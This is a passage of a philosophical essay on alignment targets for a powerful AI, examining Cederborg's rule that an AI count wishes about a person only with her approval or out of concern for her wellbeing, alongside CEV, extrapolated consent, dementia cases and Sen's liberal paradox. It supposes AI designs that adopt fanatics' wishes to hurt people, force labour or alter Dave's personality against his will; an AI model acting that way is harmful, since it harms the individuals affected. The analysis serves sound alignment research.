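Defining a person's good by her own view of it applies Harsanyi's theory to the clause. This stops the purifiers without requiring anyone's permission for ordinary kindness. But a person's extrapolated self may be very different from her. The philosopher James Griffin describes a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Giving him caviar now would do nothing for him. Harsanyi answers that the man's informed preference is for caviar with a trained palate, not without one. An AI would similarly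 have to ask what the extrapolated Steve wants for the actual Steve, not what he wants for his extrapolated self.

Steve's extrapolated self might still agree with his sister about smoking. Steve would be safe from other people's ideas about what is good for him, but not from those of a better-informed version of himself. He also couldn't easily check the result. Harsanyi points out that people with different information will reach different conclusions about what someone's informed preferences are, and here the AI would decide using its own information.

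This definition would also fail some people who need help. A woman might conclude, even after reflection, that her happiness is unimportant and that she should spend her life serving her family. Her friends' wish that she have an easier life would then not count as concern for her wellbeing. A newborn has no view of its own good, so the AI would have to imagine the adult the baby might become, which depends partly on how others treat the baby.

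If the two clauses are joined by "and", so that a wish must satisfy both, nobody's kindness could count against Steve's will, but the AI would ignore many wishes that he wants it to count. The chess rival's wish wouldn't count because it isn't concern for Steve's wellbeing. The same is true of much of what people want from their friends and lovers. Chang mentions an opera singer who performs for the pleasure of pleasing her audience. The audience's wish to hear her sing isn't concern for her wellbeing, so the AI would ignore it even though she would be delighted for it to count.

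The proud man in the table refuses all charity, so under "and" nobody's goodwill towards him counts. If anyone else won the imagined draw, they would care no more about him than the temple builder cares about the people in her way. He was refusing help, and may never have considered that his refusal would also remove other people's reasons not to hurt him.

The wellbeing clause could be limited to concern that the person endorses. If Steve "endorses" a concern whenever he would approve of the AI's counting it, this change makes the wellbeing clause redundant, because only benevolent wishes he approved of would pass it, and those already pass the approval clause.

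The change does anything else only if Steve endorses people or kinds of concern rather than each wish separately. He might be glad that his sister looks out for him and want her concern to count, even though he objects to her wish about his smoking. People sometimes do something similar when they choose who will make medical decisions for them if they become too ill. But Steve could misjudge his sister, and accepting her concern would also let in wishes that neither of them has thought of yet.

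He would also have to decide whether to welcome strangers' concern. If he doesn't, he loses its protection in the draw, as the proud man does. If he welcomes all of it, 8 billion people can again stop him from smoking. He could welcome it only when they want something he himself would consider good for him, but that is the same as defining his wellbeing by his own extrapolated view.

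## Counting only what the person would approve

The approval clause could also be a rule by itself. The AI would then count a wish about someone only if she would approve of the AI counting it, so even well-meaning people could no longer override her. But the rule's effect would depend on what "would approve" means, and Cederborg leaves most of that open.

### Liking a wish and letting it count

In Cederborg's wording, the person approves or disapproves of the AI's taking a wish into account. She can approve of that without liking the wish and without wanting it to come true. Suppose Anna smokes and her friend Ben wants her to stop:

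| Anna's attitude | Is she glad that Ben has this wish? | Does she want to stop? | Would she let his wish count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His concern touches her, but she enjoys smoking and thinks it is her own business | Yes | No | No |
| She wants to quit, but entirely by her own effort | Yes | Yes | No |
| She finds him a nag, but she wants to quit and doubts her willpower | No | Yes | Yes |
| She would rather keep smoking, but she thinks close friends should have some say in each other's lives | Yes | No | Yes |

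If the AI checked only whether Anna wanted the outcome, it would count Ben's wish even if she wanted to quit by her own effort, and ignore it even if she wanted her friends to have a say. It would also never count the chess rival's wish to beat Steve, because Steve wants to win.

Asking whether a person would approve of a wish about him is also safer than asking whether he would approve of the outcome. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* considers designs that give each person a "membrane", a formal boundary meant to protect him. It argues that Steve's membrane can't reliably protect him unless it covers the point at which a powerful AI adopts preferences about him. A reader of Cederborg's first post had suggested a weaker rule, that the AI should allow no outcome in which someone doesn't consent to being in it. Under that rule, an AI that had already adopted the fanatics' wish to hurt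 Steve could search for outcomes that he would consent to but that would still hurt him, perhaps through people he loves.

Anna can find it hard to judge whether to let a wish count, because its effect depends on which other wishes count. If 8 billion people wanted her to stop smoking, each as mildly as in Steve's case, she might let any one of their wishes count as a courtesy, but combined, they would outweigh hers. The AI would therefore have to ask her about all of them together. She could safely let a few hundred million of them count, but it is not clear whose.

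### The believer and her better-informed self

Ruth is devout. Her congregation wants her to keep her faith, and her brother wants her to give it up. She would let the congregation's wish count but not her brother's. But suppose that she would lose her faith if she knew more and had heard every argument, and that she would then let her brother's wish count but not the congregation's.

Ruth's delegate in PCEV represents a version of her who has left the faith. If that version also decides which wishes about Ruth count, the present Ruth, who prays every morning, has no say in the procedure.

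Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it became obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks a human helper should stay within a short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thinks the helper should accept a friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

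He doesn't hold an AI to the same standard. He thinks giving Fred a genie that warns him about a dangerous wish and then grants it anyway would be hardly better than shooting him. But he wants an AI to be slow to do something just because a person's distant future self would want it, and to pay close attention to what that self would object to. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this would be little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have.

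For approval, this suggests counting a wish only if both the present and the extrapolated Ruth would allow it. The AI would then ignore what her congregation and her brother want her to believe. Since the restriction rule also covers wishes about oneself, the devout Ruth could also block her extrapolated self's wish for her to leave the faith. The drawback for her is that her congregation's wish is excluded because her extrapolated self would not allow it, even though she may never become that person.

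Requiring both to agree also protects Ruth from an extrapolated self who looks down on her. A comment on Arbital's entry mentions the philosopher David Sobel's objection to theories in which an idealized version of a person advises her. The adviser might recommend death because the actual person's life looks hopeless beside a perfect one. An extrapolated self who thought this might let an enemy's wish count. The commenter suggests giving the extrapolated self only the knowledge and skills that the actual person could have acquired with enough time and resources, so that she would see her actual self as misinformed rather than hopeless.

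The AI can't simply defer to the present Ruth either. She has never heard of most of the wishes about her, so the AI has to work out what she would say if told, and her answer may depend on how they are described. Arbital discusses a similar difficulty with a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. If his answer varied wildly with how this was explained to him, Arbital suggests falling back on a simpler method, such as letting him pick his own toppings. For Ruth, a comparable fallback would be to leave out any wish that she would allow under one fair description and refuse under another.

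### When someone's earlier and present values conflict

Ruth may never turn into her extrapolated self, but people with dementia do lose values they once held. The philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall discusses two such people in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024). Mr. Amato has Alzheimer's disease and walks around his care home half-undressed, with little privacy even in his room. He doesn't mind, but he used to think that privacy was part of living with dignity. Ms. Bell happily gives family heirlooms to friends and neighbours, though keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her.

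Suppose a neighbour wants Ms. Bell to give him a vase. Today she would gladly let his wish count, but before her illness she would have refused. Philosophers disagree about which of these attitudes matters now:

- Rebecca Dresser holds that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities, so a value that Ms. Bell can no longer hold has no bearing on what is good for her.
- Ronald Dworkin would look back to her earlier values once she no longer had a coherent view of her life as a whole.
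- Agnieszka Jaworska would follow her present values for longer, as long as she could still give some account of why a thing was worthwhile and recognise that she might have reason to change her mind. In later work, Jaworska requires only that she can still care about things.

Franklin-Hall considers each value separately. If Ms. Bell still understands why the heirlooms mattered to her but no longer cares about them, she has changed her mind. If she can no longer understand why they mattered, she hasn't revised the value, and it remains her last real judgment about them even though she still values simpler things. When her daughter reminds her what the heirlooms used to mean, Ms. Bell tends to joke and change the subject, which could fit either case.

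He is writing about what is good for people and sets aside their right to run their own lives, which is closer to what the approval clause protects. His test still seems useful for approval because it depends on whether the change in someone's attitude is her own doing. Ruth hasn't left her faith, but if she did so while still understanding why she had held it, the change would be her own.

Extrapolation alone doesn't settle Ms. Bell's case. To work out what she would want if she thought better, the AI could imagine restoring the mind she had, and the vase would probably stay in the family. Or it could start from her current mind and add knowledge and intelligence, with results that are hard to guess. Yudkowsky worried that people with Alzheimer's disease, if the AI extrapolated each of them alone, might not want what most of us would call rescue.

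### Is hypothetical consent consent?

In all these cases, the AI predicts what someone would say, and nobody asks her. John Rawls also relied on hypothetical agreement when he defended two principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they had to choose without knowing their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

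Dworkin imagines a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player might say that his opponent would certainly have agreed to throw in the hand if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks this adds nothing to the real argument, which is that throwing in the hand is fair. If the winning player could answer that argument, his imaginary agreement wouldn't bind him.

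In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. In his example, a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and gives him a transfusion because the man would agree to it if awake. Later the man converts to another religion and condemns the doctor. The doctor can answer that the man lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time.

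The AI is in the doctor's position if it correctly predicts what the present Anna would say. It is not in that position if it relies on an extrapolated Ruth, who would agree only under conditions that don't hold, while the actual Ruth refuses. Ruth's case differs from the painting case because the extrapolated Ruth knows more than the actual Ruth, while the man who would have sold the painting knew less than its real owner. The extrapolated Ruth is therefore a better judge of the facts, but her agreement still doesn't count as the actual Ruth's agreement.

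Rawls's reply, which Dworkin quotes, is that an agreement nobody made can still matter if we accept the conditions under which people would have made it, or could come to accept them after reflection. Someone could defend extrapolated approval in the same way. Most of us accept that people decide better when they know more and have had time to think, so what Ruth would approve of under those conditions is some evidence of what she has reason to allow.

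This is a good reply, but it treats Ruth's approval as evidence of what she has reason to allow. As in the poker game, the justification comes from the reasons, and if Ruth doesn't see them, she hasn't agreed to anything. The reply therefore doesn't give her the say that Cederborg wanted her to have.

Dworkin's objection is much weaker against a hypothetical refusal. If the AI counts the brother's wish because an imaginary Ruth approves, it uses an agreement she never made against her. If it ignores the congregation's wish because the same imaginary Ruth refuses, it only declines to do something that other people want done to her, and it doesn't need her consent for that. A mistaken refusal can still leave her worse off, but it seems reasonable to ask for better evidence of approval than of refusal, much as Yudkowsky suggests.

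A superintelligence could also ask people outright. It would have to sort billions of wishes into a few kinds that a person could understand and answer questions about, but it would then have their real consent. However, people could sell that consent or give it out of fear.

### Approval under pressure

The designers could let delegates trade approvals during the negotiation, or they could fix everyone's approvals before it starts.

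Suppose delegates may trade them. Take again the fanatics, 1% of the population, who would cover every planet with temples and use everyone else as forced labour. If ordinary people value that outcome at −10 and heaven at 1, the random draw is worth 0.89 to them. The fanatics also want everyone else to do public penance every week. Nobody else approves of this wish for its own sake, so it doesn't count at first.

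The fanatics' delegates offer to vote for the ordinary heaven with weekly penance added, if everyone lets the penance wish count. Suppose penance reduces the value of heaven to 0.9. The ordinary delegates agree, because this is slightly better than 0.89. The fanatics agree too, as long as guaranteed penance is worth more to them than a 1% chance of temples everywhere. The AI then makes people do penance every week forever, with everyone's approval.

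If the AI settles approvals first, it considers the penance wish by itself, finds that people would refuse it, and deletes it. The fanatics can still use the draw to demand resources for temples, but their delegates no longer want anyone to do penance.

Another drawback of trading approvals is that the AI can't delete a fanatic's wish for penance until the bargaining is over, because the fanatic's delegate can't bargain for penance without knowing that the fanatic wants it. A delegate who still wanted heretics to suffer would have a reason to favour temple designs that required a lot of painful labour.

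But fixing approvals beforehand prevents some good bargains. Suppose a village choir wants Steve to sing bass every Sunday, for the sake of the music and not his wellbeing. Having him is worth 5 to the choir, and getting up early would be worth −2 to him. The choir could give him a corner of its garden, which is worth 4 to him and 1 to the choir.

| | Steve | Choir |
|---|---|---|
| He joins and gets the garden | 4 − 2 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
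| The AI has already deleted the choir's wish | 0 | 0 |

If the AI settles approvals first, it asks whether Steve would let the choir's wish count without getting anything in return, and he would not. With the wish deleted, the choir's delegates have no reason to offer him the garden. Most jobs depend on this kind of trade, since few people would do them unpaid. Later trades might recover some of the loss.

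Steve could instead agree beforehand to let the choir's wish count if he gets the garden. But then other people could agree to let the penance wish count if the fanatics give up their temples. To allow Steve's bargain and forbid theirs, the designers would need to ban threats.

They would first have to define what happens to someone if the other side proposes nothing. A proposal is a threat if it makes her worse off than that, and an offer otherwise. Steve loses nothing by turning down the choir, but ordinary people also lose nothing by turning down the fanatics, because they face the random draw whether or not the fanatics propose anything. By this definition, the penance deal is an offer. It becomes a threat only if we compare it with a world in which people have a right not to be used as forced labour. Someone would have to write that right, and every other one, into the AI, which Yudkowsky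 refused to do.

The ban would also have to specify whether motives matter. The fanatics sincerely want their temples and aren't making a special effort to pressure anyone. Suppose also that the choir says it will rehearse under Steve's window until he joins. This sounds like a threat if the choir picked the spot to annoy him, but perhaps not if it has rehearsed there for 20 years.

Dworkin gives a reason to prefer approvals that people would give without pressure. Suppose his poker player would have accepted some rule before the game only because the other player insisted and he badly wanted to play. He couldn't have complained of duress if he had actually agreed, but he never did, and he can say he was lucky that nobody asked him. The AI might similarly predict that Anna would give in to a hard bargain, but she isn't bound by an agreement she never made. Her giving in would show what she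 wanted to avoid, not that she wants the wish to count.

### When she has no view, and when others have views about her approval

Anna won't have a view about every wish. For example, she may not care whether a stranger hopes she will wear blue. Her answer may also be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", or inconsistent, which he calls "muddle". His example of muddle is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he had none. Anna might count a former lover's wish to have her back when she was lonely, then regret it as soon as the AI acted on it.

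If the AI treated the lack of a view as approval, it would count any wish too strange for her to form an opinion about. Yudkowsky's caution about saying yes is a reason to leave such wishes out. Leaving them out is usually harmless, but if she has no view about goodwill, the AI won't count other people's goodwill towards her, and she loses its protection in the imagined draw, like the proud man who refuses all charity. Nearly all adults would welcome goodwill if asked, so the danger is to people who can't understand the question.

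Other people may also have wishes about what Anna approves of. Her father might want her to let only her own community's wishes count. His wish is about her, so it counts only if she would approve of it. If Anna's aunt wants her to approve of the father's wish, the aunt's wish also counts only if Anna would approve of it. The same rule applies to any further wish about her approval, provided the AI works out what she would approve of before it adopts any wish to change that.

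Steve's refusals create a more serious problem. When he refuses to let Fred's wish to hurt him count, he expresses a preference about one of Fred's wishes. If this is a preference about Fred, it counts only if Fred would approve, and Fred wouldn't. Everyone could then cancel everyone else's refusals. The designers can avoid this by treating approvals and refusals as part of the rule, not as wishes subject to it.

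They also have to choose when to determine approvals, and the obvious time is just before the delegates' single vote on a successor AI. But Anna might regret at 300 an approval she gave at 30. If the successor asks her again, it will have had centuries to influence her answer. Predicting her later approvals has the same weakness. Yudkowsky noticed a related difficulty in CEV, which extrapolates what people will value even though its own output will do much to shape their values. He was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

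### Infants, the dead and people who don't exist yet

Cederborg's rule protects the people whose wishes the AI draws on. The proposal on Arbital would include every living human, even young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and people frozen after death if anyone can revive them. These groups can't vote on anything now, but they will live in the future the AI creates, and it seems worse to ignore powerless people who are alive than powerless people who are dead.

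However, including an infant doesn't give her any views. As Yudkowsky points out, the idea that a baby should grow into an adult comes from her genes and parents and isn't in her mind at six months. An AI that extrapolated her without outside influence might turn her into a very powerful mind that never became recognisably human. He expects most people would want to prevent this, even without the baby's consent, and he would leave the decision to them.

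If the approval clause were the only rule, and having no view counted as disapproval, the AI would ignore parents' wish that their baby learn to talk. It could instead consider what she would approve of as an adult, but that depends on how people raise her. If she grows up in a sect, she may well approve of the sect's wishes about her, though the same wishes might horrify her if she grew up in another family.

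The dead at least had views, and a man who asked his family to burn his letters would not have approved of a biographer's wish to read them. Franklin-Hall argues that a value someone can no longer reconsider because of dementia remains his last verdict. If so, it is hard to see why it should lapse when he dies. Arbital's entry leaves the dead out of the extrapolation because the living are a simple group to agree on and can choose to include the dead if that seems fair. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who can't complain about being left out. A reader replied that the living aren't such an obvious choice, because others could argue for everyone who has ever lived or for future generations. If the dead are left out, the rule also wouldn't protect Szilard from someone who wanted the AI to recreate him and make him suffer.

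This rule is harder to apply to future people because the AI's decisions help determine who they will be. A couple might want a daughter who devotes her life to the violin. Depending on what the AI does, they could have a girl who would approve of that wish or one who would hate it. The AI can't consult the daughter before it has helped decide which girl she will be.

Approval could give no protection to minds that the AI makes to order. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would want a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. If the designers extended the approval clause to artificial people, the 90% could ask for ones who approved of everything their owners wanted to do to them. The designers could refuse to count approval that someone had built into a mind, but parents also shape what their children approve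 of, so the designers would need some way to tell built-in approval from the effects of upbringing. It seems safer to consider how well such a mind's life would go, whatever it approved of.

### Animals and other sentient beings

CEV draws only on humans, so other sentient beings matter to the AI only as much as humans would care about them after extrapolation. An AI that drew only on the head of the company that built it, or only on men, would pose a similar danger to everyone else. The people it drew on might care about everyone else after extrapolation, but nobody outside the group would want to depend on that.

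There is even more reason to worry about animals. People tend to care less about beings unlike them, and they have caused farm animals immense suffering for the small benefit of taste. With a superintelligence, they could cause suffering on a much larger scale. They might spread wildlife to other planets, where many animals would starve or die of disease as they do on Earth, or run huge numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. This is an argument for building the interests of all sentient beings into the AI's goal from the start, although practical difficulties might outweigh it.

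Arbital gives several reasons to draw only on humans. If people ought to care about animals, they will do so after extrapolation. If they ought not to, building in animals' wishes would make a mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange wishes, such as to rule as emperors over other animals that suffer. The entry acknowledges that the people running the project could use similar arguments to leave out everyone but themselves, so it relies more on a political reason. Animals aren't sponsoring the project and can't get angry if it leaves them out, so living humans are a group that people could agree on without a fight. This may help keep the peace among humans, but it doesn't protect animals.

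Much of Arbital's worry is about giving animals a share of the decision, but the approval clause could protect animals without giving them one. The AI could ignore wishes about a pig that the pig wouldn't approve of. The pig would have no delegate, so its own strange wishes wouldn't influence anyone's future.

The AI would still need to work out what a pig would approve of. It could extrapolate the pig until the pig understood the question, but the result would probably no longer be a pig. It could go by what the pig seeks and avoids, but this shows only that the pig doesn't want pain, not what it would think of a farmer's wish. Or a human trustee could answer for the pig, but she would presumably consider what was good for it, so the clause would protect the pig's wellbeing rather than require its approval.

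Even a perfect answer wouldn't prevent most of what people do to animals. For most farmers, the pigs' suffering is a side effect of producing cheap meat, like the suffering of people whom an indifferent temple builder forces to work. To exclude the wish for cheap meat, the AI would have to treat it as a wish about pigs because of its effect on them. Wishes for houses, roads and wheat fields would then count as wishes about the animals living on the land. Those animals could block nearly everything people want to build or grow, and without delegates they would have no one to negotiate a compromise for them.

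## Personal authority against the wishes of everyone else

A person who can stop an AI from counting other people's wishes about her has final authority over part of her own life. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that a group can't always give even two of its members this kind of authority and also act on the preferences all its members share.

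Sen started from the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if most people are nosy enough to have a preference about it. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) listed the general problem among those of social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. He asked how a society can accommodate people's rights and liberties "while giving adequate recognition to their preferences".

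### One book and two readers

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude thinks it is filth and wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but he would prefer that Prude had to.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
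| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the group lets each man decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. Suppose it also follows the unanimity principle, so that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle, after Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist and sociologist whom Econlib, an economics website, credits with the idea. The group then has to rank the options as follows:

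1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is up to Prude. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is up to Lewd. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

These rankings form a cycle. If nobody reads the book, the group overrides Lewd's wish to read it. If Prude reads it, the group overrides his wish not to. If Lewd reads it, the group ignores both men's preference that Prude read it instead.

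The same thing can happen if the two people's rights have no option in common. Suppose Ann has the last word between options A1 and A2, and Ben has it between B1 and B2. Suppose also that they rank the four options like this, from best to worst:

- Ann: B2, A1, A2, B1
- Ben: A2, B1, B2, A1

Ann's right makes the group rank A1 above A2, and Ben's makes it rank B1 above B2. Both prefer A2 to B1 and B2 to A1. The group therefore ranks A1 above A2, A2 above B1, B1 above B2, and B2 above A1, which is another cycle. If Ann and Ben each had the right to decide how the group ranks the same pair of options, the group's ranking would be contradictory whenever they disagreed.

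Sen's theorem shows that no rule can accept every possible combination of preferences, follow the unanimity principle, and let each of at least two people decide between one pair of options. *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) calls the theorem "simple but startling", and it is startling because each requirement is so weak. Whichever matters a group assigns to two of its members, some combination of preferences will produce a contradiction.

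### The restriction rule applied to the book

Prude doesn't want to read the book and doesn't want Lewd to read it. Lewd wants to read it and wants Prude to read it too. Suppose that neither man's wish about the other comes from concern for his wellbeing, and that neither would approve of the AI counting the other's wish about him. The restriction rule then deletes both of those wishes.

The rule now counts only Prude's wish not to read the book himself and Lewd's wish to read it. These wishes are compatible, so Lewd reads the book and the cycle disappears. But their actual preferences haven't changed, and both would still rather Prude read it. The rule accepts any wishes people may have and lets each man decide about his own reading, so it gives up unanimity.

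How much this matters depends on what the unanimous preference is based on. Suppose Alice and Bob are neighbours who hate each other. Alice loves blue houses and hates red ones, while Bob loves green and hates yellow. Each would gladly live in an ugly house if the other had to as well, so both prefer a red house for Alice and a yellow one for Bob to the colours they like. The restriction rule gives Alice a blue house and Bob a green one. Both are worse off by their own preferences, but they lose only the pleasure of spiting each other. The choir that couldn't offer Steve a garden in return for his singing lost something more valuable.

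The rule doesn't always let Lewd decide what he reads, either. If Prude wants to protect him from a corrupting book, the wellbeing clause may allow that wish to count, as it allows the wish that Steve stop smoking.

Both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so they might approve a package that has Prude read it. To see what they would have to approve, suppose Prude values his first, second and third choices at 10, 4 and 0, and Lewd values his at 10, 6 and 0.

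| What the two men agree to | What happens | Value to Prude | Value to Lewd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The AI ignores their wishes about each other, and Lewd reads | 0 | 6 |
| The AI may count all their wishes | Their delegates bargain as if a coin toss would pick either man's first choice | 7 | 5 |
| Prude will read the book | Prude reads | 4 | 10 |

If the AI merely counted all their wishes again, Prude's delegate would hold out for a coin toss that might result in nobody reading the book. No other deal would be better for both men, but the toss would leave Lewd worse off than if he had agreed to nothing, so he would refuse to let Prude's wish count on its own. They can regain the outcome they both prefer only if each can approve the other's wishes on condition that the AI uses them for that outcome.

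### Rights that people can trade away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard built this sort of exchange into the rights themselves in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974). Under his proposal, a person loses a right if using it would lead to a result no better for her than the one she was trying to avoid, once other people had used their own rights and everyone had acted on the preferences they all shared.

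Prude would use his right to avoid reading the book. Lewd would then use his right to read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself, so Prude's right lapses. Lewd's right doesn't lapse, because he would use it to avoid his worst outcome, so using it can't leave him worse off. Prude therefore reads the book, and the unanimity principle still holds.

In Gibbard's best-known example, Angelina would most like to marry Edwin but would settle for a judge who is willing to marry her. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. This has the same structure as the book example, so Edwin's right to stay single lapses and he marries her. That seems fine if Edwin thinks it over and proposes, but much less fine if an AI works out that he would give up his right and marries him to Angelina without asking.

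Sen was sceptical of such contracts because somebody has to enforce them. If Prude promised to read the book, someone would have to check that he wasn't just turning the pages. An AI could easily watch him, but the right was supposed to keep others from supervising his reading.

The approval clause can make approvals as firm as the rights in Sen's theorem, if the AI settles them before the negotiation, or more like Gibbard's rights, if people can trade them.

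### Discounting meddlesome preferences

In *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), the economist Julian Blau traced the paradox to meddling. A cycle can arise in the book example only if both men meddle, meaning that each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. Suppose the group ranks nobody reading the book above Prude reading it because of Prude's right, Lewd reading it above nobody reading it because of Lewd's right, and Prude reading it above Lewd reading it by unanimity. Prude's own ranking, from best to worst, must then be nobody, himself, Lewd. The gap in his ranking between nobody and Lewd includes the whole gap between nobody and himself, so he cares more about what Lewd reads than about what he reads himself. By the same reasoning, Lewd cares more about what Prude reads. A cycle in the opposite direction would also require both men to meddle.

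This suggests a weaker filter than the restriction rule. It would delete a person's wish about someone else only if she cared about it more than about the same matter in her own life. It would resolve the book example, but it wouldn't protect Steve from 8 billion people who each care a little about his smoking and much more about their own habits, because all of their wishes would still count.

In 1970, Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for collective choice than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. He made this more precise in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), where a person can have a preference without wanting it to count. Prude might prefer reading the book to letting Lewd read it but think that Lewd's reading is none of his business. If he holds this preference back, the preference for Prude's reading the book is no longer unanimous, and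 Lewd reads it. Sen proved that the paradox cannot arise in a society where even one person respects everybody's rights in this way, because a preference is unanimous only if everyone supports it.

Sen's proposal lets the person who has a wish decide whether it counts, while the approval clause gives that decision to the person the wish is about. Sen can rely on the wisher because his society already has rights and only a unanimous preference can conflict with them, so one person who sets a wish aside can prevent the conflict. In a design without such rights, one tolerant person out of billions would make no difference. Fanatics, whose wishes most need restricting, would also be the least likely to set them aside.

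On the "republican" view of freedom defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person isn't free if others have the power to interfere with her at will, even if they never use it. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, Christian List argues that this freedom has much the same formal structure as Sen's rights and leads to the same paradox. He also argues that republicans can't easily escape the paradox by restricting which preferences people may have. This seems right, since on their view a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Cederborg's Steve is in a similar position if he is safe only because nobody happens to want to hurt him. The restriction rule avoids this dependence because the AI won't count hostile wishes even if people have them.

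Some also hoped that the conflict might ease if rights took account of how differently people understand the same events. For example, Prude sees lending Lewd the book as corrupting him, while Lewd sees it as a favour. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even then.

### Rights as permitted actions

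In Sen's account, rights affect how a group ranks outcomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person who uses a right instead settles some fact about the world, and the group chooses only among the options that remain. Prude decides not to read, Lewd decides to read, and the group has nothing left to rank. This removes the cycle, but Lewd still reads the book, and both men would prefer that Prude read it instead.

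Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed a similar view in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), where a right is a set of actions that a person may take. In a simplified version of their example, two colleagues each choose a white or a blue shirt in the morning without knowing what the other will wear. Ann wants to match Ben, but he wants to look different from her. Ann picks blue and Ben picks white. Given Ben's choice, Ann would rather be wearing white, so her right would exclude this outcome under Sen's definition, even though she chose her own shirt and nobody interfered.

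When rights are actions, the result can also depend on who acts first. If the book is lying on a table and Prude gets there before Lewd, Prude can read it to keep it out of Lewd's hands. Both men prefer this outcome to Lewd's reading it, and they reach it without a contract and without anyone losing a right.

Personal authority is probably closer to what most people mean by a right, but it offers less protection against a superintelligence. Suppose Dave may crack his knuckles and nobody may stop him. An AI with the goal of ending the habit could still arrange his life so that he loses interest in it. The designers could forbid that too, but they would have to think of every method in advance. The restriction rule instead keeps the AI from adopting the goal of changing him.

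### Cederborg's argument about Dave

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that no Group AI can have SPADI, the feature that gives each person a meaningful say in which preferences about her the AI adopts. A Group AI is any AI describable as doing what a group wants it to do. His argument depends on a case with several stipulations:

- The AI gets its goal entirely from billions of people. Dave wants to go on being someone who likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person.
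- People disagree about nothing else, not even how much of the world's resources each of them should get. They all agree that everyone feels equally strongly about Dave's habit.
- The AI can change Dave without any relevant side effects, and nobody would think that this violated his rights.
- Everyone, including Dave, accepts that ending his habit is the will of the group.
- Nobody has a view about individual autonomy, or about whether an AI should do what the group wants.

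The argument then goes like this:

1. A Group AI does what the group wants.
2. On any reasonable definition, this group wants Dave changed.
3. Every Group AI would therefore change him.
4. An AI that changed him would be acting on a preference about him that he had no control over, since he opposes the change and it serves no other purpose.
5. No AI with SPADI would therefore change him.
6. No AI can both change Dave and leave him alone, so no Group AI has SPADI.

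The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. If Cederborg is also right that an AI without SPADI is unsafe for individuals, the conclusion would rule out every Group AI, including every version of CEV that does what humanity wants.

### Would CEV leave Dave alone?

CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and Dave disagrees with everyone else. But the definition on Arbital refers to what "most existing humans" would want after extrapolation, and here everyone except Dave wants the same thing. Wishes about Dave are therefore nearly unanimous, unlike wishes about pizza toppings.

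CEV allows a few strong preferences to offset many weak ones, so a strong enough wish could protect Dave, but Cederborg stipulates that everyone feels equally strongly. Even without that stipulation, if CEV simply summed 8 billion people's wishes, Dave would need to care about 8 billion times as much as the average person who wanted him changed. In real life he would be safe because hardly anyone cares about a stranger's knuckles.

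The designers could require unanimous agreement before the AI did anything. The AI would then leave Dave alone, but a single objector could also block any other action. Cederborg can reply that an AI that leaves Dave alone isn't doing what this group wants, as even Dave admits, so it isn't a Group AI.

A second response is that real people care about autonomy. Most of us would hate to have our personalities altered because other people found us annoying, and we might want an AI to let each person decide such things for themselves. If so, an AI that did what humanity wanted would adopt something like SPADI.

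Cederborg replies that nobody in his example has such wishes, and that two designs can act alike in some situations without being the same. If everyone cared only about maximising the amount of cheesecake, a Group AI, an AI with SPADI and an AI built to maximise cheesecake would all make cheesecake, but they would do different things for people with other tastes.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks a Group AI could have SPADI, because a Group AI that protected Dave because people valued autonomy would stop protecting him if they changed their minds. It is a weaker reply to someone who only asks whether a Group AI would be safe for the people who actually exist, since they do have views about autonomy. To answer that person, Cederborg needs his claim that these views can't determine the rule that combines them.

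### No group will before a rule

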